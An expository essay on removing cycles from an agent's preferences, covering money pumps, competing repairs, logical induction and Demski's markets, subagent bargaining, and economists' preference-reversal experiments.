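An agent can easily remove a cycle from its preferences, but there are many ways to do it, and each leaves the agent wanting something different. Consistency alone doesn't determine which way is right.

### Several repairs for one fault

Suppose an agent will trade 1 apple for 2 bananas, 1 banana for 2 cherries, and 1 cherry for half an apple, in either direction. A trader gives the agent an apple for 2 bananas, swaps the bananas for 4 cherries, and swaps the cherries for 2 apples. The agent has as many bananas and cherries as before, but one apple fewer. This is a money pump, and the trader can repeat it as long as the agent has enough fruit. If the trader uses all the apples from each round in the next, 1 apple becomes 1,024 after ten rounds.

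The trader doubles its apples because the three rates multiply to 2 × 2 × ½ = 2. To stop the loss, the agent can bring the product to 1 by halving any one rate or by dividing all three by the cube root of 2, about 1.26. The last column shows what the agent would then choose if offered 4 apples, 6 bananas or 10 cherries.

| Repair | Value of a banana | Value of a cherry | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
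| 1 apple for 1 banana | 1 apple | 0.5 apples | 6 bananas |
| 1 banana for 1 cherry | 0.5 apples | 0.5 apples | 10 cherries |
| 1 cherry for a quarter of an apple | 0.5 apples | 0.25 apples | 4 apples |
| Divide every rate by 1.26 | 0.63 apples | 0.40 apples | 4 apples |

All four repairs produce coherent preferences, but each produces different ones. An agent that has traded apples for bananas all its life, and has hardly thought about cherries, has little reason to spread the change evenly by dividing all three rates by 1.26.

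### No proof settles what a banana is worth

Inconsistent beliefs can also be corrected in more than one way. A reasoner that gives 60% to both a sentence and its negation could move to 50–50, 60–40 or 40–60. But one of the two sentences is true, so the correction can be judged on accuracy as well as consistency, and a later proof may show which sentence should have had the higher probability.

The traders inside a logical inductor can profit from underpriced theorems as well as from contradictions. When preferences over fruit form a cycle, a trader can profit from the cycle, but it can't profit from being right that a banana is worth half an apple, because no share pays out on that claim.

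Facts can still change an agent's exchange rates. If it wants fruit only for the calories, it can work out every rate from a table of calories. The table can correct its beliefs about fruit, but not establish whether calories are what it should ultimately want. Philosophers disagree about whether there are facts about what is ultimately better. If there are, nobody has a procedure that lists them the way a search for proofs lists theorems.

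Consistency alone wouldn't lead beliefs to the truth either, but as the deductive process proves more theorems, fewer sets of probabilities are consistent with them. The set of coherent exchange rates doesn't shrink in this way.

The contrast is less sharp for sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. The logical induction criterion doesn't determine where the probability of such a sentence settles, so two logical inductors could settle on different numbers. Preferences are similar in this respect, but proofs fix the right answer for a very large class of other sentences, and there is no such class of preferences about what is ultimately better.

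The arbitrariness also matters less for beliefs than for preferences. Any claim about what a program outputs within a given number of steps can be either proved or refuted, so a sentence that can be neither proved nor refuted never concerns the result of a particular finite calculation. An agent's exchange rates, however, affect its decision whenever someone offers it a choice of fruit.

### The order of repair

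If an agent corrects one inconsistency at a time, the result can depend on which one it notices first. *Periodic Sequences of Arbitrage* (Cross, Kozyakin and colleagues, 2011) models this with currency dealers who at first know only the rates for their own currency. Suppose the rates between dollars, euros and sterling are inconsistent. The first dealer to learn the rate between the other two currencies asks for a correction that makes all three rates consistent. The dollar dealer would correct the dollar–euro rate, the euro dealer the euro–sterling rate, and the sterling dealer the sterling–dollar rate. The same inconsistency can therefore be corrected in three ways, as in the fruit example.

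With four currencies, correcting one inconsistent exchange rate can create another inconsistency. Currency dealers are only an analogy for an agent revising its preferences, but the arithmetic is the same. Suppose our agent also trades dates, at 8 for an apple, 4 for a banana and 2 for a cherry. All its rates would be consistent if an apple were worth 4 cherries instead of 2. But if the agent looks only at apples, bananas and cherries, it might decide that a banana is worth 1 cherry. The rates among those three fruits would then be consistent, but a banana would be worth 4 dates if traded directly and only 2 if traded for a cherry first.

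Cross and colleagues imagine an arbiter who knows all the exchange rates and decides which inconsistency to reveal next. Each correction changes one of the rates between three currencies to make those three rates consistent. If the rates were consistent except for one that was wrong by some factor, the arbiter can reach every consistent set in which each original rate is multiplied by a whole-number power of that factor.

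In the fruit example, the factor is 2. By Cross and colleagues' formula, a series of at most 90 corrections can reduce the value of an apple from 2 bananas to 1/512 of a banana without changing how the other fruits compare with one another. Another series of at most 96 corrections can raise it to 2,048 bananas. In both series, each correction removes a real inconsistency, and the final rates are coherent. Other series never reach coherent rates. If the arbiter keeps repeating them, the rates cycle or move towards zero or infinity.

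An agent can avoid this by looking at all its rates together. It could keep its three apple rates and recalculate the others from them, which would make a banana worth 1 cherry. If it kept its banana rates instead, a banana would still be worth 2 cherries and an apple would be worth 4. Either method gives coherent rates immediately, but the result depends on which fruit the agent uses as its standard.

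The order in which proofs arrive can affect a simple reasoner's beliefs too, but a logical inductor's probability for a theorem converges to 1 whatever the order. By contrast, if an arbiter has persuaded an agent to value an apple at 1/512 of a banana, no later proof will correct that preference.

### Why become more coherent and not less?

Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes a professor who prefers job contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. A dean charges $20 for each swap, and after three swaps the professor has the original contract and $60 less. Gustafsson takes such exploitation as a reason to think cyclic preferences are irrational.

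In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace defends the view that we can learn something about how agents will develop from arguments of this kind. But she has also raised a serious objection to them. The agent approved of every swap, and the loss of the apple is just the sum of those swaps. Even if the loss looks bad, it is unclear why the agent should revise its opinion of the swaps rather than its opinion of the loss.

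The agent's exchange rates imply that 1 apple is worth 2 apples, and therefore 4, 8 and so on. Since it will also exchange apples for the other fruits, its preferences imply that very different baskets of fruit are equally good. Grace compares this to logic, where any statement follows from a contradiction. An agent that can justify any evaluation can justify becoming either more or less coherent.

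The agent could even become coherent by ceasing to care how much fruit it has. It would then accept any trade, and a trader could take all its fruit without taking anything the agent still valued.

A common reply is that the agent also cares about its final holdings. It can compare its fruit before and after the round, without using the faulty exchange rates, and see that it has lost an apple and gained nothing. This reply works for most agents we are likely to think of, though it may not work for someone who enjoys haggling enough to give up an apple for it. It assumes that the agent remembers what it started with, prefers more fruit to less, and gives this preference priority when it conflicts with the exchange rates.

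AI Impacts, a research group, compares a creature that always values a red ball at 12 blue ones with a creature that values them inconsistently. The two are much alike, except that the consistent one wastes less. This suggests that an agent can become coherent without giving up much of what it wanted. But the difference counts as waste only if we already assume that the balls are worth having.

*Agency and Coherence* offers an explanation of coherence that doesn't require agents to see anything wrong with their preferences. In a lifeless environment, incoherent agents lose resources only when they happen to meet a trap. *Agency and Coherence* argues that once coherent agents exist, they will seek out incoherent ones and exploit them. This assumes an environment where such exploiters exist and where agents that lose resources become rarer. It would explain why coherent agents become common,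 but it doesn't give an incoherent agent a reason to reform. Being coherent also doesn't give one set of exchange rates an advantage over other coherent sets. If agents need cherries to survive, those that trade them away for too little may die out, however consistent they are.

Philosophers have a similar dispute about beliefs. According to Daoust (2020), John Broome is convinced that we ought to be consistent but can't find a satisfactory argument for it, while Niko Kolodny holds that there is no reason to be consistent as such, because what matters is having true beliefs. Even on Kolodny's view, at least one of two contradictory beliefs needs correcting, because they can't both be true. An agent with cyclic preferences can't appeal to truth, so its reason to correct them has to come from some other preference that it is unwilling to give up, such as wanting more apples.

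### Avoiding losses without a single ranking

The agent can also stop the loss without choosing a repair. Suppose it keeps all three repairs that halve a single rate, and accepts a trade only if the trade leaves it no worse off under any of them. It will then give at most 1 banana for an apple, so it rejects the trader's opening offer of an apple for 2 bananas. It also won't give up an apple for fewer than 2 bananas. No series of trades it accepts can leave it worse off under any of the three repairs.

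These preferences are incomplete because, for some pairs of options, the agent neither prefers one nor regards them as equally good. Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems*, explains how this differs from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose whichever pot gains an extra dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if a dollar comes with the egg. Having several aims is not enough to make preferences incomplete. As *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out, a shopper who cares about both apples and oranges can still rank every basket of the two.

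*An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. In *The shape of incomplete preferences*, Nau drops this axiom and shows that a set of expected-utility rankings, rather than a single ranking, then represents the agent's preferences.

Incomplete preferences can still lead to a loss if the agent is careless. Under the three repairs, 12 cherries are worth between 3 and 6 apples, so the agent has no preference between the cherries and either 4 or 5 apples. If it accepts any swap that isn't clearly worse, it might trade 5 apples for the cherries and then the cherries for 4 apples. But its preferences don't require either trade. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down, under which an agent that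 has given up 5 apples would refuse to trade the cherries for 4.

Thornley argues that this policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can plan backwards from the last one. He adds that if the agent doesn't know which trades are coming, a loss may be due to ignorance rather than a defect in its preferences.

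Thornley also reviews the theorems cited to show that an agent must either maximise expected utility or accept avoidable losses. None of them shows this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't involve losses, Dutch book arguments restrict only beliefs, and the complete class theorem assumes complete preferences. Gustafsson has a money-pump argument for completeness, but it assumes that the agent won't follow a policy like Thornley's. Gustafsson's arguments for the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms assume completeness.

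Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, develops a similar rule for choosing among whole plans and proves that it protects an agent from sure losses, even under uncertainty. An agent that follows the rule might still come to behave as if its preferences were complete, because its earlier choices can rule out later ones. Petersen shows that this can happen when the agent discovers options it hadn't considered, but only up to a point. Suppose the options fall into groups, and the agent can compare any two in the same group but none in different groups. However many choices it faces, the number of options it still chooses between arbitrarily will never fall below the number of groups.

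In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that incomplete preferences do give an agent a reason to complete them. In their example, two people share a pizza and accept a new topping only if both prefer it. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one likes anchovy least and the other likes it most. The first therefore vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and the second vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. If they agree in advance to give up these vetoes with suitably chosen probabilities, they can expect anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which is better for both. A single agent with the same incomplete preferences could make the same commitment.

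The example assumes that the pair consider each trade separately and expect the same offers. An agent following Petersen's rule chooses among whole plans, so it doesn't miss such gains. Wentworth replied that this agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as if it had complete preferences. Petersen answers that several plans were acceptable at the start, and that following one doesn't mean the agent preferred it. They disagree partly about whether preferences consist in what an agent does or in what it would have been willing to do.

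Neither position gives the agent a particular ranking to converge on. Wentworth and Lorell leave open which complete preferences would result and treat this as a matter for bargaining. If Thornley and Petersen are right, the agent may never need a single ranking. Similarly for beliefs, a reasoner that buys a share only below 40 cents and sells it only above 60 can avoid Dutch books without having one exact probability. A logical inductor can't do this because it has to publish one price per sentence.

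An observer can also mistake incomplete preferences for a cycle. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), forcing fully rational people to choose between things they can't compare can make them look less than rational, and AI developers generally collect data on human preferences this way. If someone made our cautious agent name one exchange rate for each pair of fruits, it could give the three rates that the trader exploited at the start, because each is acceptable under at least one of its rankings. Allowing the agent to decline to answer would remove the apparent cycle without changing its preferences.

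### Finding the inconsistency

Finding an exploitable cycle is often much easier than deciding how to repair it. If an agent has an exchange rate for every pair of 1,000 goods, a program can express the value of each good in apples and check whether the remaining 498,501 rates agree with those values. If some pairs have no rate, or the rates for buying and selling differ, the program can instead replace each rate with its logarithm, which turns a profitable cycle into a loop whose numbers add up to more than zero. The standard Bellman–Ford algorithm finds such a loop in about a billion steps for 1,000 goods, which takes an ordinary computer seconds.

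The number of goods alone can make it hard to rank combinations of them. An agent that ranks baskets by which of 60 fruits they contain has more than a billion billion baskets to compare.

Preferences are even harder to check when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a ticket pays 1 apple if a certain sentence is true, and the agent will exchange the ticket for 0.6 apples. This exchange rate is the agent's probability for the sentence. A trader who can make a sure profit by trading such tickets has found a Dutch book. Checking these preferences for coherence is therefore at least as hard as checking beliefs, and nobody knows a fast general method for checking beliefs.

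Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, which Thornley also discusses, derives an agent's probabilities from its preferences among gambles. An agent with incoherent beliefs therefore can't have fully coherent preferences among gambles. But proofs can correct the incoherence that comes from its beliefs. Suppose a ticket pays one apple if a mathematical sentence is true. If the agent proves the sentence, it learns that the ticket is worth a whole apple, but it must still decide how many bananas to accept for the ticket.

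## Proposals for a process that makes preferences coherent

An agent can learn from a proof that a ticket is worth an apple, but something other than the proof has to determine how many bananas to accept for the ticket. Several proposed processes might do this. Most use the traders from logical induction, and the processes differ mainly in what settles a trade.

### Values as the result of a long calculation

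In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski proposes treating an agent's utility as a logically uncertain variable. The agent doesn't know this utility but has expectations about it, and may revise them in any way that doesn't make them too easy to exploit. In a later discussion, he suggests that for a person, the variable could be the values they would reach after unlimited philosophical reflection.

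Suppose the agent's reflection follows a definite program that outputs the value of a banana in apples on each day of reflection, and that these outputs converge. "The final value of a banana is more than half an apple" is then a precise mathematical sentence, so the traders in an ordinary logical inductor can buy and sell shares in it. The deductive process settles their bets when it proves or refutes the sentence. Claims about the worth of a banana would otherwise have no payout.

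The theorems about logical inductors then apply, so the expected value of a banana converges. If the value of a basket is provably the sum of the values of its contents, the expected value of the basket approaches the sum of the expected values of its contents.

But there may be no such proof. If the reflection stops after a known number of steps, running the program answers every question. If it settles only eventually, there may be no way to tell that it has. A banana's value could stay at 0.6 for a billion days and then fall to 0.4. "From some day on, the value stays above a half" can be true without being provable, and in that case its probability converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1. Two logical inductors that use the same program could therefore converge to different expected values for a banana.

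Someone also has to write the program, which must specify the order in which the agent reconsiders its exchange rates, because a different order can lead to different final values. Each order defines a different variable, and the inductor provides no way to choose between them. The proposal makes the agent's estimates coherent, but it assumes a formula for the agent's final values already exists.

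### A disagreement about fixed utility functions

Demski's post argues against the view that utility must be a computable function of a complete description of the world. His example is a button the agent can press on any day. Pressing it at some point is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. No program can compute this utility from the history of the world, because however many days pass without a press, the agent may still press the button later.

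The agent can have expectations about it anyway. Suppose it gives a probability of 10% to never pressing the button, 45% to pressing it on the first day, 22.5% to the second, and so on, halving each day. Its expected utility starts at 8. After three days without a press it is about 0.6, and after ten days about −9.8. (As Demski notes, such an agent would simply press the button immediately.)

Vanessa Kosoy, who extended logical induction to incomplete models, objected that the example relies on computable probabilities. Suppose instead that a machine picks a random program on the first day and presses the button if and when that program halts. The machine is easy to simulate, but no program can compute the probability that it ever presses the button, because that is the probability that a random program halts.

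Demski accepts that logical induction doesn't guarantee correct beliefs about such questions. If each day the agent has some good reason to wait, it might never press the button yet remain confident that it eventually will, because nothing it can prove would contradict that belief.

He does sketch an argument that an agent with no reason to wait would eventually press the button. If it never did, the sentence "The agent never presses the button" would remain consistent with every theorem, so the sentence's probability would stay above some positive number. Pressing the button today would then look almost certain to succeed, while waiting would not, so the agent would press it after all.

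Kosoy wanted to see a rigorous theorem, and the sketch does have a gap. The estimate for pressing today is a conditional probability, which is a ratio of two prices. If the price of "the agent presses the button today" falls towards 0, tiny errors in the prices can make the ratio badly wrong. The agent in the five-and-ten problem similarly misjudges an action it never takes.

The two also disagree about what human values are like. Demski thinks reflection may lead to values that a program can approximate better and better but never compute, and he sees no reason to assume anything simpler. Kosoy doubts logical induction is the right framework, and finds it fairly easy to imagine having a fixed utility function with inconsistent time discounting.

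Such a discount might divide the value of a reward by 1 plus the number of days until it arrives. The agent then prefers 10 apples today, worth 10, to 15 apples tomorrow, worth 7.5. But between 10 apples in 30 days and 15 in 31 days, it prefers the 15, because the values are about 0.32 and 0.47. A trader could charge it a fee now to switch to the 15 apples, and another fee on day 30 to switch back. The only fault is in how the agent treats delay. It already knows what apples are worth to it, so there is no unfinished calculation to bet on.

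Kosoy can also imagine that people's values are more or less fixed, and that philosophical debate about them is a show put on for strategic reasons. Neither researcher offers evidence about people that would settle this. Demski's stronger argument is that if we can model values that no program can compute, we should hesitate to rule out that people have them. Kosoy would rather see which values a well-tested general theory of rationality allows, and then try to describe human values within those limits.

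### Markets in goods that never pay out

Demski has since considered markets that aren't limited to shares in sentences. In *Market Logic II* and the post before it, traders can buy and sell goods of any kind, such as a banana or an afternoon off, at prices between 0 and 1 dollar. They profit by buying a good before its price rises or selling it before the price falls, so whether a trade makes money depends only on later prices. Someone outside the market can fix a good's price permanently, as a proof fixes the price of a theorem. Demski points out that a sufficiently rich trader could do the same from inside by buying or selling whenever the price moved.

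The philosopher Brian Skyrms described a similar market in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, where he starts from coherence over time instead of at a single moment. Suppose that tomorrow either an apple and an orange will cost $1 each, or an apple will cost $2 and an orange $1. Today an apple costs $1 and an orange $3. A trader can sell an orange it doesn't yet have and spend the $3 on three apples. Tomorrow the apples will be worth $3 or $6, and the orange it owes will cost $1, so it makes at least $2. To rule out such profits, an apple must cost between one and two times as much as an orange today, because it will tomorrow.

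This rule compares prices only with other prices, so it can apply to an agent's preferences as well as its beliefs. For beliefs, Skyrms shows that a coherent agent's probability today must equal its expected future probability, so its probabilities form a martingale. *Convergence in Radical Probabilism* (1994) then applies the standard martingale convergence theorems.

Those theorems also limit how much the probabilities can fluctuate. Joseph Doob's upcrossing inequality implies that a martingale between 0 and 1 rises from below 0.4 to above 0.6 at most twice on average. But this average is calculated from the agent's own probabilities, and the bound requires the agent to be coherent about its future beliefs from the first day, which an agent with limited time can't be sure of.

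Demski's market may not need this assumption. The nth trader arrives on day n with 1/2^(n+1) dollars. It can't spend money it doesn't have, and it must keep a dollar in reserve for every share it sells without owning. If the traders bring only money, their combined wealth never exceeds a dollar. Suppose the 20th trader, which starts with about half a millionth of a dollar, puts all its money into one good whenever the price is below 40 cents and sells everything when the price is above 60. Each round of buying and selling multiplies its money by at least 1.5. After 36 rounds it would have more than a dollar, which is impossible, so the price can rise from below 40 cents to above 60 at most 35 times after the trader arrives.

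This limit follows from Demski's rules, but he has not published a convergence theorem, and he calls his definition of the market incomplete. The limit is much lower than the 63 million swings calculated earlier for a logical inductor, mostly because this trader reinvests its winnings, while the trader in that calculation never held more than one share.

A price can settle without being right, though. In one of Demski's examples, Alice has 70 cents to invest in a good and Bob has 30 cents to bet against it. Their trades balance at a price of 70 cents. If their budgets were swapped, the price would be 30 cents. If nothing ever pays out and neither of them changes their mind, neither loses any money and the price stays where it is, so the final price depends on how much money each of them started with.

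The market also gives each good a single price in dollars, which determines the exchange rates between goods. The agent's preferences over the goods are therefore consistent from the first day, as in an auction that starts with numerical rewards, and there is never a cycle to repair like the one between apples, bananas and cherries.

### What can be proved without a built-in logic

Logical induction leads to ordinary probabilities partly because it evaluates bets using worlds in which every sentence is either true or false. According to Demski, Sam Eisenstat has privately worked out a version for intuitionistic logic, which does not assume this. In that version, the prices of a sentence and its negation don't have to add up to a dollar.

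Demski assumes neither logic in his market. The market-maker, the program that sets the prices and handles all trades, arranges any contract it can offer without risk to itself. If a trader could never lose by exchanging good G for good H, Demski interprets this as "G implies H". He then looks for contracts that behave like "not", "and" and "or". The contract "not G" pays a dollar minus the price of G, so if G costs 30 cents, "not G" is worth 70 cents. He finds two kinds of "and" and two kinds of "or".

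| Contract | What it pays | Value |
|---|---|---|
| G or not G, first kind | the more valuable of the two | 70 cents |
| G or not G, second kind | both together, up to a dollar | $1 |
| G and not G, first kind | the less valuable of the two | 30 cents |
| G and not G, second kind | whatever both together are worth above a dollar | 0 |

Some familiar laws of logic still hold. "Not not G" is worth exactly as much as G, and G implies "G or H" for either kind of "or". But "G or not G" is no longer certain under the first kind. It is worth at least 50 cents, but it is worth a dollar only if G is worth nothing or a dollar. Under the second kind, "G or not G" is always worth a dollar, but "G or G" can be worth more than G. If G is worth 30 cents, "G or G" is worth 60.

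Demski believes that combinations of these contracts can approximate any payout of the type he considers, but he hasn't proved it. He also leaves open when a market would come to treat a good as simply true or false. He suggests using this logic for ideas that nobody has yet made precise. That may suit preferences, since a proof is unlikely ever to set the price of "a worthwhile career" at exactly 0 or 1. But the laws restrict only how the price of a contract relates to the prices of the goods in it, not the prices of the goods themselves.

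### The order of traders as a preference

A researcher proposed in 2026 that a logical inductor may already have preferences, in the order in which it lists its traders. In the five-and-ten problem, a pessimistic trader near the top of the list can keep the agent taking the $5. Garrabrant treats this as a failure, but the researcher interprets it as a strong preference for the $5.

The traders are again those of a logical inductor. The deductive process settles their bets about what the agent does, but bets about what would have followed from another action are void. The process has no unique end point, since any ordering of the traders produces a logical inductor, and each ordering may lead to different preferences. The researcher hopes to find out which utility functions fit the choices that a given ordering leads to.

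The proposal is a research programme with no theorems so far. Its author admits that a logical inductor is a poor tool for studying how preferences relate to limited computation, because it eventually has to run every trader. One idea is to guard only against simple traders and list the simplest first, but the author has not found a version that seems well founded.

A reviewer worried that this approach recognises only preferences that show up in behaviour. The author replied that these are the only preferences there are, if we use preferences to predict actions. If the agent's choice kept causing errors in its own predictions, some trader would get rich by betting on the 10 and might eventually change the choice.

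That reply doesn't cover the original problem case, in which the agent's predictions about taking the $5 are all correct and it never tests its predictions about taking the $10. It would refuse $1,000 for the same reason. If it learned what the larger amount was worth, it would take the money, so its refusal seems better explained by a false belief than by a preference.

Nothing guarantees that the preferences would be coherent, either. Suppose the agent repeatedly faces three choices: A or B, B or C, and C or A. A rich trader bets that B would turn out badly in the first choice, C in the second, and A in the third. The agent then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Each bet is about the option the agent rejects, so the trader never loses. By the same reasoning as in the five-and-ten problem, the agent could keep choosing in this cycle forever while its probabilities met the logical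 induction criterion.

### Agreements between parts of an agent

The last approach treats the agent as a group of parts, each with its own coherent preferences. The parts do the trading, and their preferences determine whether a trade is good.

In John Wentworth and David Lorell's pizza example, *Why Not Subagents?* gives each topping one score for John and one for David. Mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy are worth 2, 3 and 1 to John, and 1, 2 and 3 to David. John therefore vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

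Suppose they start with either mushroom or anchovy, with equal probability, and then receive one offer. The offer is pepperoni 60% of the time, mushroom 20% of the time, and anchovy 20% of the time. Before they know the starting topping or the offer, they can agree to give up some vetoes.

| Agreement | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | John's average | David's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 30% | 50% | 1.8 | 2.3 |
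| Both give up their veto | 10% | 60% | 30% | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| John gives up his veto, and David gives up his with probability 1/3 | 10% | 40% | 50% | 1.9 | 2.4 |

If both simply give up their vetoes, David is worse off, because the pair swap away from anchovy more often than they swap to it. Drawing lots to decide whether David gives up his veto corrects this. They then end up with anchovy as often as they did when both had vetoes, and 10% of the time they get pepperoni, which both prefer, instead of mushroom. The same argument works whatever scores they give the toppings, provided both rank pepperoni above mushroom.

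If David loses the draw and gives up his veto, the pair rank pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last. If he keeps his veto, they still rank mushroom last but won't swap pepperoni and anchovy in either direction. Wentworth and Lorell count this second case as maximising utility too, because the pair's choices fit a single set of scores in which pepperoni and anchovy are equal.

Even this small case has more than one possible ranking, and John and David could agree on probabilities other than 1/3. With these scores, any probability between 1/6 and 2/3 leaves both at least as well off as having no agreement. John would prefer a higher number and David a lower one. Different offers would change the range. The preferences they end up with therefore depend on what they wanted at the start, how they bargain, and which offers they expect.

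Wentworth and Lorell say their argument is not fully rigorous. The parts must expect the same offers, be able to make any agreement they like, and succeed in reaching one. They must also plan ahead when they make the agreement but ignore the future when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this odd combination could arise if a designer or evolution set the preferences in advance.

A commenter on the post doubted that the parts would always reach an agreement. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation secret, in general no voluntary trading scheme without an outside subsidy can guarantee every trade that would benefit both. Parts of one mind might be able to inspect each other's preferences, but anyone making the argument would have to show that they can.

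### Coalitions that keep their differences

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks that an agent's parts need not merge into one. *Coalitional agency* contrasts this idea with his earlier argument that as AI systems become more intelligent, their goals will become more systematic, until the systems pursue a single simple goal. This might not happen, partly because agents often try to protect the goals they already have.

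In 2025 Ngo proposed a separate mechanism for each of the coalition's tasks. A betting market like the one in logical induction would make its predictions, and an auction like that of Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer would choose its actions. The coalition's parts would vote on what to value, because nothing ever reveals the right answer about values, so a prediction market couldn't settle bets on them.

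The voting rule Ngo favours picks one ballot at random. Suppose two parts have one vote each, and each values its own favourite option at 1, the other's favourite at 0, and a compromise at 0.7. If both vote for their favourites, each gets 0.5 on average. If both vote for the compromise, each gets 0.7, so they have a reason to form a coalition. But if one part breaks the agreement and votes for its favourite, it gets 0.85 on average and the other gets 0.35, so the agreement has to be binding. Ngo also notes that the rule rewards parts for starting out with extreme demands.

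The vote produces a probability for each option rather than a ranking. Ngo regards this as an advantage over adding up the parts' utilities. If Alice and Bob each care only about how much cake they get, a coalition that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities will either give all the cake to one of them or be indifferent to who gets it.

Critics replied that this is less bad than it sounds, because if Alice's utility is proportional to her amount of cake, she should be happy with an even chance of slightly more than twice as much. One critic added that the parts would want a merger that can't be improved for one of them without harming another, and that such mergers produce a single maximiser of expected utility. Ngo answered that these deals soon fail in less ideal conditions, since each side gains by lying during the negotiations and the loser gains by backing out afterwards. The critics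 seem to be right if the parts can verify and enforce their agreements, but if they can't, Wentworth and Lorell's agreements are in doubt too.

Another commenter suggested running a second market for values alongside the one for probabilities. In a theory developed by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, an event's expected utility is a probability-like measure of how far the event ought to happen, divided by the event's probability. Each of these two numbers could be set by its own market. The commenter admits that settling bets in the second market would be somewhat circular, because the right price would be whatever the coalition eventually agreed on.

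### Which of these processes provably converge

Only Demski's first proposal has a theorem that corresponds to coherence in the limit, because it uses a logical inductor. Given a formula for the agent's final values, the agent's expectations about those values become coherent in the limit, but no program can calculate in general when the expectations will be close to their limits. The theorem doesn't show that the reflection described by the formula converges, or that it leads to coherent values.

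Skyrms's convergence results require an agent that is already coherent over time. In Demski's market, a trader's wealth limits how often a price can swing, but Demski has not fully defined the market, and the limit doesn't determine which prices are right. Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agreement can fill each gap in a group's preferences. They don't calculate how many agreements a large set of options would need, or which ranking would result. Ngo describes his own theory as vague and tentative.

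The currency model of Cross and colleagues shows that different series of reasonable repairs can lead to different preferences. A theorem guaranteeing the same preferences every time would therefore have to restrict the order of the repairs or add something that settles what the goods are worth. None of these proposals does either in enough detail for anyone to calculate how long an agent with incoherent preferences would take to become coherent.

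## What happens when incoherent preferences are exploited in experiments

Since the 1980s, economists have run money pumps on volunteers to see whether losing money makes people's preferences more consistent. They usually exploit preference reversal, in which someone chooses one gamble over another but puts a higher price on the gamble they turned down.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

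*Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003), a review of this research, includes a pair of gambles used in several experiments. The safer gamble wins $4 with probability 35/36 and otherwise loses $1. The riskier one wins $16 with probability 11/36 and otherwise loses $1.50. Each is worth about $3.85 on average. Many people choose the safer gamble but ask for more money to sell the riskier one.

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic predicted this pattern. They had noticed that people's choices between gambles depended mostly on the chance of winning, while the prices they set depended mostly on the size of the prize. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), they suggested that people set a price by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards. If they adjust too little, they overprice the riskier gamble. When people played for real payoffs,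 32% of responses combined a choice of the safer gamble with a higher price for the riskier one, and only 5% showed the opposite inconsistency. Carelessness alone would probably not produce such a large difference.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) to discredit the finding as far as economics was concerned. But the reversals persisted even when real money depended on people's decisions.

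An experimenter can exploit a reversal through a series of trades. Suppose someone prefers the safer gamble but prices it at $3 and the riskier one at $5. The experimenter sells them the riskier gamble for $5, swaps it for the safer one, and buys that back for $3. The person ends up with no gamble, as they started, but has lost $2.

They could prevent this by lowering one price, raising the other, or changing their choice. In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman investigated where the fault usually lies by also asking people to choose between each gamble and a sum of money. In 620 reversals, the sum lay between the person's two prices. Only 10% of these involved a cycle among the choices. In 66%, the person chose the sum over the riskier gamble, despite having priced that gamble higher, and their choices fitted a single ranking. Most of these reversals were therefore inconsistencies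 between pricing and choosing, unlike the professor's cycle of choices among three contracts.

Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found real cycles when they had 576 people make choices without naming any prices. About 14% of the sets of three choices formed a cycle in the direction that matches the usual preference reversal, and 3% formed one in the opposite direction.

### Losing money to the experimenter

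Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien published an early money-pump experiment in 1985. Participants chose between the gambles in six pairs and priced all twelve, then did the same again in a second run. In one group, the experimenters exploited every reversal once at the end of each run. They had not described the money pump beforehand, but had warned participants that they might have to make any trade their answers implied. Another group completed both runs without being exploited. Braga gives these averages:

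| Group | Reversals per person, first run | Reversals per person, second run | Price gap per reversal, first run | Price gap per reversal, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not exploited | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |
| Exploited | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |

The number of reversals fell by about a third in the exploited group and by a ninth in the other. Multiplying the number of reversals by the average gap gives the amount a trader could take from each person in one pass through the six pairs. This amount fell from about $7.90 to $2.80 in the exploited group, and from about $9.10 to $5.70 in the other.

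Braga concludes that exploitation made people less inconsistent. The percentages overstate the evidence for this, because the exploited group began with more reversals than the other group and ended with almost the same number. If the difference in the first run was partly due to chance, so was some of the improvement. The price gaps also shrank without a money pump, so practice probably accounts for part of the change.

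Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu ran a simpler experiment in 1990. They showed each of 83 participants three pairs of gambles, one pair at a time. For each pair, participants said which gamble they preferred and named a fair price for each gamble. If the answers were inconsistent, the experimenters took money from the participant through one round of trades and asked about the same pair again, repeating this until the answers were consistent before moving on to the next pair.

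On the first pair, 29 people reversed. They needed an average of 1.7 rounds of losses to become consistent. The results for all three pairs show how far the lesson carried over:

| People who reversed at first sight of a pair | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already exploited on an earlier pair | none yet | 5 of 29 | 1 of 40 |
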